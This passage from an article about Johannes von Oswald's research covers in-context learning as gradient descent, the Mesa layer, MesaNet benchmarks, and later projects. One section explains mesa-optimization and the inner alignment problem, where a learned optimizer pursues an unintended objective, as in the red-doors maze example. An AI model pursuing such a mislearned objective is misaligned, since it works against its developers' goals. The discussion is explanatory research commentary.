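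"Gradient descent" may also be too narrow a name for what transformers learn. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, including von Oswald, trained linear transformers on regression tasks with different amounts of noise. The models beat GD++. They used updates with a term resembling momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and scaled down their predictions when the data were noisy. The team also proved that GD++ is a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This brings their account closer to that of researchers who had argued that transformers use higher-order methods instead of gradient descent.

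The question was still open in 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, includes the gradient-descent account among its standard results but adds that the training data shape the algorithm. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proves that transformers can also imitate gradient descent on the loss used for predicting discrete symbols, a task closer to language. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) describes evidence that rare examples influence language models more than common ones do. This effect would be expected if the models learn from their errors, but methods other than gradient descent also learn from errors.

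Other recent work is less favourable. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression failed when the input distribution changed. Hill and colleagues concluded that the models had partly memorized features of their training data, and the 2026 paper calls the theory unsettled even for simple functions. Von Oswald's one-layer model also failed when the input range changed, but gradient descent failed in the same way. Failure on unfamiliar inputs is therefore evidence that transformers do not solve least squares exactly, but it does not by itself rule out a gradient step tuned to the training data.

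*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a tiny trained transformer was about as accurate as four steps of gradient descent, although it seems too simple to carry out four steps by the known construction. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) instead considers a direct solution by the exact formula. This formula involves a division, which gradient descent approximates by repeated multiplication and addition.

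### Mesa-optimization and AI safety

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in an AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, and if the model it produces is also an optimizer, they call the model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

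Hubinger and colleagues worried that a system might carry out powerful optimization that its developers never intended, and that it might optimize for the wrong thing. In their example, an agent learns to find the exits of mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red objects, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. They call the task of making the mesa-objective match the training objective the inner alignment problem.

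Von Oswald uses "mesa-optimizer" in a narrower, more technical sense. His models search for the weights of a small linear model, and their inner objective is to predict the sequence accurately, which is also what training rewards. They do not plan or pursue goals in the outside world. They still fit the 2019 definition fairly well, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms that search through parameters as optimizers. Von Oswald and colleagues described their result as a toy example of mesa-optimization and called for research outside controlled settings.

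Early ascent resembles the maze problem but is harmless. Predicting each element from the one before it was the right objective in training, but in the regression task it led the models to process y₁ and x₂ as if they were connected. The experiments therefore support the claim that ordinary training can produce an inner optimizer, but they provide no evidence that such optimizers develop dangerous goals.

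The paper disappointed some readers interested in alignment. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2022 version, a critic wrote that if the theory were true of GPT, it would be "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild". The critic objected that the abstract reads as if the paper explains GPT, although the experiments cover small models on toy problems, but praised the paper as good interpretability research.

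Von Oswald acknowledged this limit to a safety audience in *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, his talk at the Alignment Workshop in December 2023. He said the team did not really study language models and worked in a "very, very toyish setting", and he called one of his probe results cherry-picked. He speculated that an inner optimizer might help explain chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

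The talk was purely technical and did not mention AI risk or governance. His homepage does not mention either subject, and he does not appear to have taken a public position on them. The closest he has come is the hijacking paper, which discusses security in sensitive uses such as clinical decisions and robot control.

Von Oswald notes on his homepage that Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed the gradient-descent work on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2024, and that Andrej Karpathy did so in October 2025. In May 2026 he gave a talk on mesa-optimization at Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich.

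## Research at Google: the Mesa layer, MesaNet and later projects

The sequence-prediction experiments suggested that a transformer builds up, layer by layer, the linear model that best fits its input. If that is right, one layer that computes this model directly should be able to replace many. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the Mesa layer, in their mesa-optimization paper. They also meant it as a test of their account of trained transformers, since a correct account should suggest ways to improve them.

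On artificial linear systems, a single Mesa layer made better predictions than six layers of linear self-attention. This only partly supports the researchers' account, because least squares is the right method for those systems, and a layer that computes the least-squares solution was bound to do well on them.

### The Mesa layer

An attention layer turns every position in a sequence into three lists of numbers, called the key, the value and the query. In a regression task, the keys are the example inputs, the values are their targets and the query is the new input. The Mesa layer uses all the keys and values so far as a training set. It finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

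½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½Λ‖Φ‖²

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values. The first term is the squared error of the linear model Φ on every pair. The second is a regularizer, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting noise, and training sets its strength Λ. The problem has an exact solution:

Φ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + ΛI)⁻¹

The layer's output is Φ applied to the query. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and the second is 1 + 4 = 5. If Λ is negligible, Φ is 10/5 = 2 and the prediction for the query 3 is 6, which is correct. Two steps of gradient descent had reached only 4.5. If Λ is 1, Φ is 10/6 and the prediction is 5. The penalty makes the prediction less accurate here because the data contain no noise.

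Linear self-attention uses only the first sum. The second sum corrects for overlap between keys, which matters when keys have more than one number. DeltaNet, an alternative design, takes one gradient step on the newest key-value pair. The table shows what three kinds of layer return for each key after storing the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 4 under the key (0.6, 0.8).

| | Query (1, 0) | Query (0.6, 0.8) |
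|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 2 | 4 |
| Linear self-attention | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| DeltaNet, with a step size of 1 | 3.68 | 4 |
| Mesa layer, with a negligible regularizer | 2 | 4 |

Linear self-attention mixes the two values together. DeltaNet gets the newest pair right but damages the older one, and the Mesa layer keeps both.

### Test-time training

All three layers can be seen as forms of test-time training, which means fitting part of a model to the current input while the model is being used. The idea has become important because standard attention uses more memory and more computation per token as the text gets longer, since a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recurrent networks instead compress the past into a memory of fixed size.

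Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *MesaNet* that several leading recurrent designs, including Mamba2, xLSTM and DeltaNet, are closely related. Each can be derived as a small linear model that learns from the input, usually by one gradient step on the newest pair. Other designs change the learning rule. Titans adds momentum, and Longhorn solves its problem exactly but measures the error only on the newest pair. Atlas, which another group developed at the same time as MesaNet, fits a sliding window of recent pairs. The Mesa layer fits all the pairs so far and solves the problem completely at every position.

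### Why the first version did not scale

The original Mesa layer avoided recalculating the inverse matrix from scratch. It kept the inverse, R, and corrected it whenever a new key k arrived:

R ← R − (R k kᵀ R) / (1 + kᵀ R k)

In the example with Λ = 1, R starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first key and to 1/6 after the second. The prediction is then 10 × 1/6 × 3 = 5, as before. Updating R this way takes little computation when the model is in use, and the layer doesn't have to store earlier tokens.

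The formula made training slow because each R depends on the one before. The computation has to move through a text one token at a time, while AI chips are fast only when they can do many multiplications at once. The formula also had no safe way to forget old pairs. Making them fade means dividing R by a number below 1 at every step, which can make R grow without limit. The regularizer fades too, because it enters only through R's starting value.

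At 400 million parameters, this version trained about ten times more slowly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, was about 3.2 points (23%) higher. Von Oswald and colleagues attributed this to the lack of forgetting and dropped the old layer from further comparisons.

### How MesaNet works

MesaNet, which the team released in June 2025 and revised in 2026, is a language model with the general structure of a transformer. It keeps the feed-forward networks and replaces the attention layers with a new version of the Mesa layer. For each token, the new layer does the following:

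1. It computes a key k, a value v and a query q, along with two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate γ sets how much of the past to keep, and the input gate β sets how strongly to store the new pair.
2. It updates two running matrices, G ← γG + βvkᵀ and H ← γH + βkkᵀ. These are the two sums from the exact solution, with older pairs fading.
3. It solves the equation (H + Λ)q* = q for q*.
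4. It outputs Gq*.

Forgetting helps when the pattern in a text changes. Suppose the second pair in the example were (2, 8), because the rule had changed from y = 2x to y = 4x. With a negligible regularizer, the layer would fit a slope of 18/5 = 3.6 without forgetting, and 16.2/4.1, or about 3.95, with a forget gate of 0.1.

In the third step, the layer solves the equation with the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique from the 1950s, instead of the old recursion. The method starts from a rough guess, measures the remaining error, and improves the guess in a series of steps, choosing each direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Because the layer adds Λ afresh each time, the regularizer no longer fades, and strong forgetting no longer makes the calculation unstable.

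This method also made parallel training possible. Most of the solver's work consists of multiplying H by a list of numbers p. Leaving the gates aside, H is a sum over earlier keys, so

Hp = Σᵢ kᵢ(kᵢ · p)

This is the formula for linear self-attention, with keys in place of values. Existing fast code for this calculation divides a text into chunks, stores the running matrix only at chunk boundaries, and handles all the positions within a chunk at once. Von Oswald and colleagues run the same calculation inside every solver step.

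A MesaNet solves millions of these equations in a single pass during training, so small numerical problems can matter. One problem arose with texts, often computer code, that repeat the same token many times, which the team called "screaming at your language model". On such texts, the layer adds the same key to H repeatedly, which made the calculation unstable when the layer forgot almost nothing. The team fixed this by keeping the forget gate slightly below 1. It also kept Λ at 0.25 or more.

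### MesaNet compared with transformers and other recurrent networks

The main comparison used models with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. They shared the same overall architecture, tokenizer, data and data order, and had nearly the same number of parameters. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each main design. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity is averaged over six collections of text, and lower is better. The other columns are accuracies in per cent.

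| Model | Perplexity | Global reasoning | In-context recall | Word unscrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 41.62 | 37.67 | 4.19 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 43.86 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens | 13.97 | 45.68 | 40.84 | 6.66 |
| Full transformer | 13.79 | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

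MesaNet was the best purely recurrent model in all four columns. Its lead over Gated DeltaNet was too small to mean much in global reasoning, but clearer in recall. It also led the recurrent models in both categories at 400 million parameters. A hybrid that alternates Mesa layers with Hawk, a simpler recurrent layer, had a slightly lower perplexity than MesaNet, at 13.75, but was worse at recall.

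MesaNet and the transformer tied in average perplexity, but they did better at different positions in a text. Most of the recurrent models predicted about the first 64 tokens better than the transformer did, and MesaNet stayed ahead beyond token 512, but the transformer was better later in the text. The average therefore depends partly on how long the texts are. On Lambada, whose passages average 78 tokens, MesaNet had the lower perplexity, 26.78 against 27.16. On Qasper, a collection of research papers, the transformer had the lower perplexity, 12.86 against 13.13.

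The largest gap is in recall, which tests whether a model can find a fact that appeared earlier in its input. A better solver probably couldn't close this gap, because a recurrent network has to compress a text before the question appears, while a transformer keeps the whole text and can look back at it. Each matrix can also hold only a limited amount. MesaNet's keys have 128 numbers, so one attention head can't store more than 128 unrelated pairs without errors, however well it fits them.

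To check how much the benchmarks depended on long contexts, the team trained transformers that could use only a short stretch of text at a time. On eight popular reasoning tests, a model limited to four tokens averaged 49.62%, against 51.62% for the full transformer and 50.49% for MesaNet. Those tests are evidently a poor measure of how well a model uses long contexts, so the team reported them separately. The "global reasoning" column contains the tests on which access to more text clearly helped.

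On texts of about 4,000 tokens, twice the training length, the transformer's average perplexity rose to 60.5, while MesaNet's was 11.7. However, the transformer limited to its last 1,024 tokens scored 12.0, so a model can get a good perplexity on long texts without using most of what came before. MesaNet's score is therefore weak evidence that it makes good use of long contexts.

These figures come from MesaNet's own developers. They designed the comparison carefully but acknowledge that the shared architecture may not suit every recurrent layer. Mamba and xLSTM each introduced their layers within their own architectures, which the comparison leaves out.

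### The cost of solving at every token

MesaNet achieves its extra accuracy by doing more computation. With k solver steps, a Mesa layer needs roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as the layers in Mamba2 or xLSTM, and the main results used 30 steps. Von Oswald and colleagues call this the model's biggest shortcoming. The slowdown in generating text is smaller than the increase in operations, because much of the time is spent moving data in and out of memory. In tests on Nvidia's H100 chip, MesaNet generated text about as fast as Gated DeltaNet, although simpler linear attention was much faster than both.

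Many of the 30 steps are unnecessary. In each layer, only one or two attention heads need more steps as the text gets longer, while the rest need few throughout. When the team let each calculation stop once its error was small enough, the average fell to about 9 steps with no loss of accuracy. Cutting the number of steps equally everywhere hurt performance more, especially late in the text. So a MesaNet can use more computation on difficult inputs, whereas the amount standard attention uses depends only on length.

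The developers suggest two further ways to reduce computation. The heads that need the most steps usually forget almost nothing, so their solutions probably change little from one token to the next, and the solver could start from the previous token's solution. Those heads might also be able to go back to the original recursion after training, since it fails only when a layer forgets.

### Randomized algorithms in transformers

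In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024), von Oswald, Seijin Kobayashi, Yassir Akram and colleagues trained transformers to use random numbers supplied with the input. The three named researchers contributed equally, and Akram presented the work at ICLR in 2025. Ordinary training rewards good average performance, which gives a model no reason to use randomness. The team instead averaged the loss on each input over several random seeds, raised the result to a power q, and then averaged over inputs. Suppose one model always succeeds on half of the inputs and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every input. Their average losses are equal, but any q above 1 favours the second model. In a memory task with too many items to store, models trained with a high q chose at random what to keep, so no input made them fail every time. A majority vote over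 many seeds then made recall almost perfect. The method also worked for colouring small graphs and searching a grid for treasure. However, it multiplies the memory and time needed for training by the number of seeds, and the team describes it as a first conceptual step.

### Cooperation among learning agents

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, asked how self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. Von Oswald is the third of nine authors on the paper, which also appeared at ICLR in 2025. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate, but agents that learn independently tend to betray each other. One reason is that each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the other is learning too. The team gave an agent a memory of many successive games, so it could observe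 how its partner changed and influence what the partner learned. A partner usually learns from a batch of parallel games, so a single move has only a tiny effect on it. The new training rule, COALA-PG, credits each move with later rewards across the whole batch and adds up these small effects instead of averaging them away. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas and in a harder game that required coordinated sequences of actions.

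### Looped and depth-grown language models

Two papers with researchers at the Technical University of Munich study repeated computation on a larger scale, using whole blocks of layers. Von Oswald had a supervisory role in both, and the author notes credit him and the other senior authors with "equal in-depth feedback and guidance". *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studied models that start shallow and grow during training by copying their middle layers. Growing made training 29% faster, and the finished models relied more on their later layers, which contribute little in ordinary transformers. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, February 2026) compared grown models with looped models, which run the same layers several times, and found similar patterns of internal activity. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best grown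 model scored 48.02% on simple reasoning tasks such as tracking the values of variables, against 34.62% for a standard model. Repeating four of its middle layers during use raised accuracy further on some tasks, up to double on a word-copying test, although it had not been trained to loop. One or two repetitions worked best, and additional ones often reduced accuracy. Looped models with fewer distinct layers did worse on factual knowledge, so repetition seems to help reasoning more than knowledge.

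### Hardware

Von Oswald has also begun working on hardware with Charlotte Frenkel, a co-author of *MesaNet*. His homepage describes the aim as running neural networks on "the hardware substrates they deserve" but gives no technical details. Tristan Torchet joined them as a student researcher in December 2025. The subject might interest von Oswald because the first Mesa layer used little memory and few operations per token but was poorly suited to the chips available to train it.
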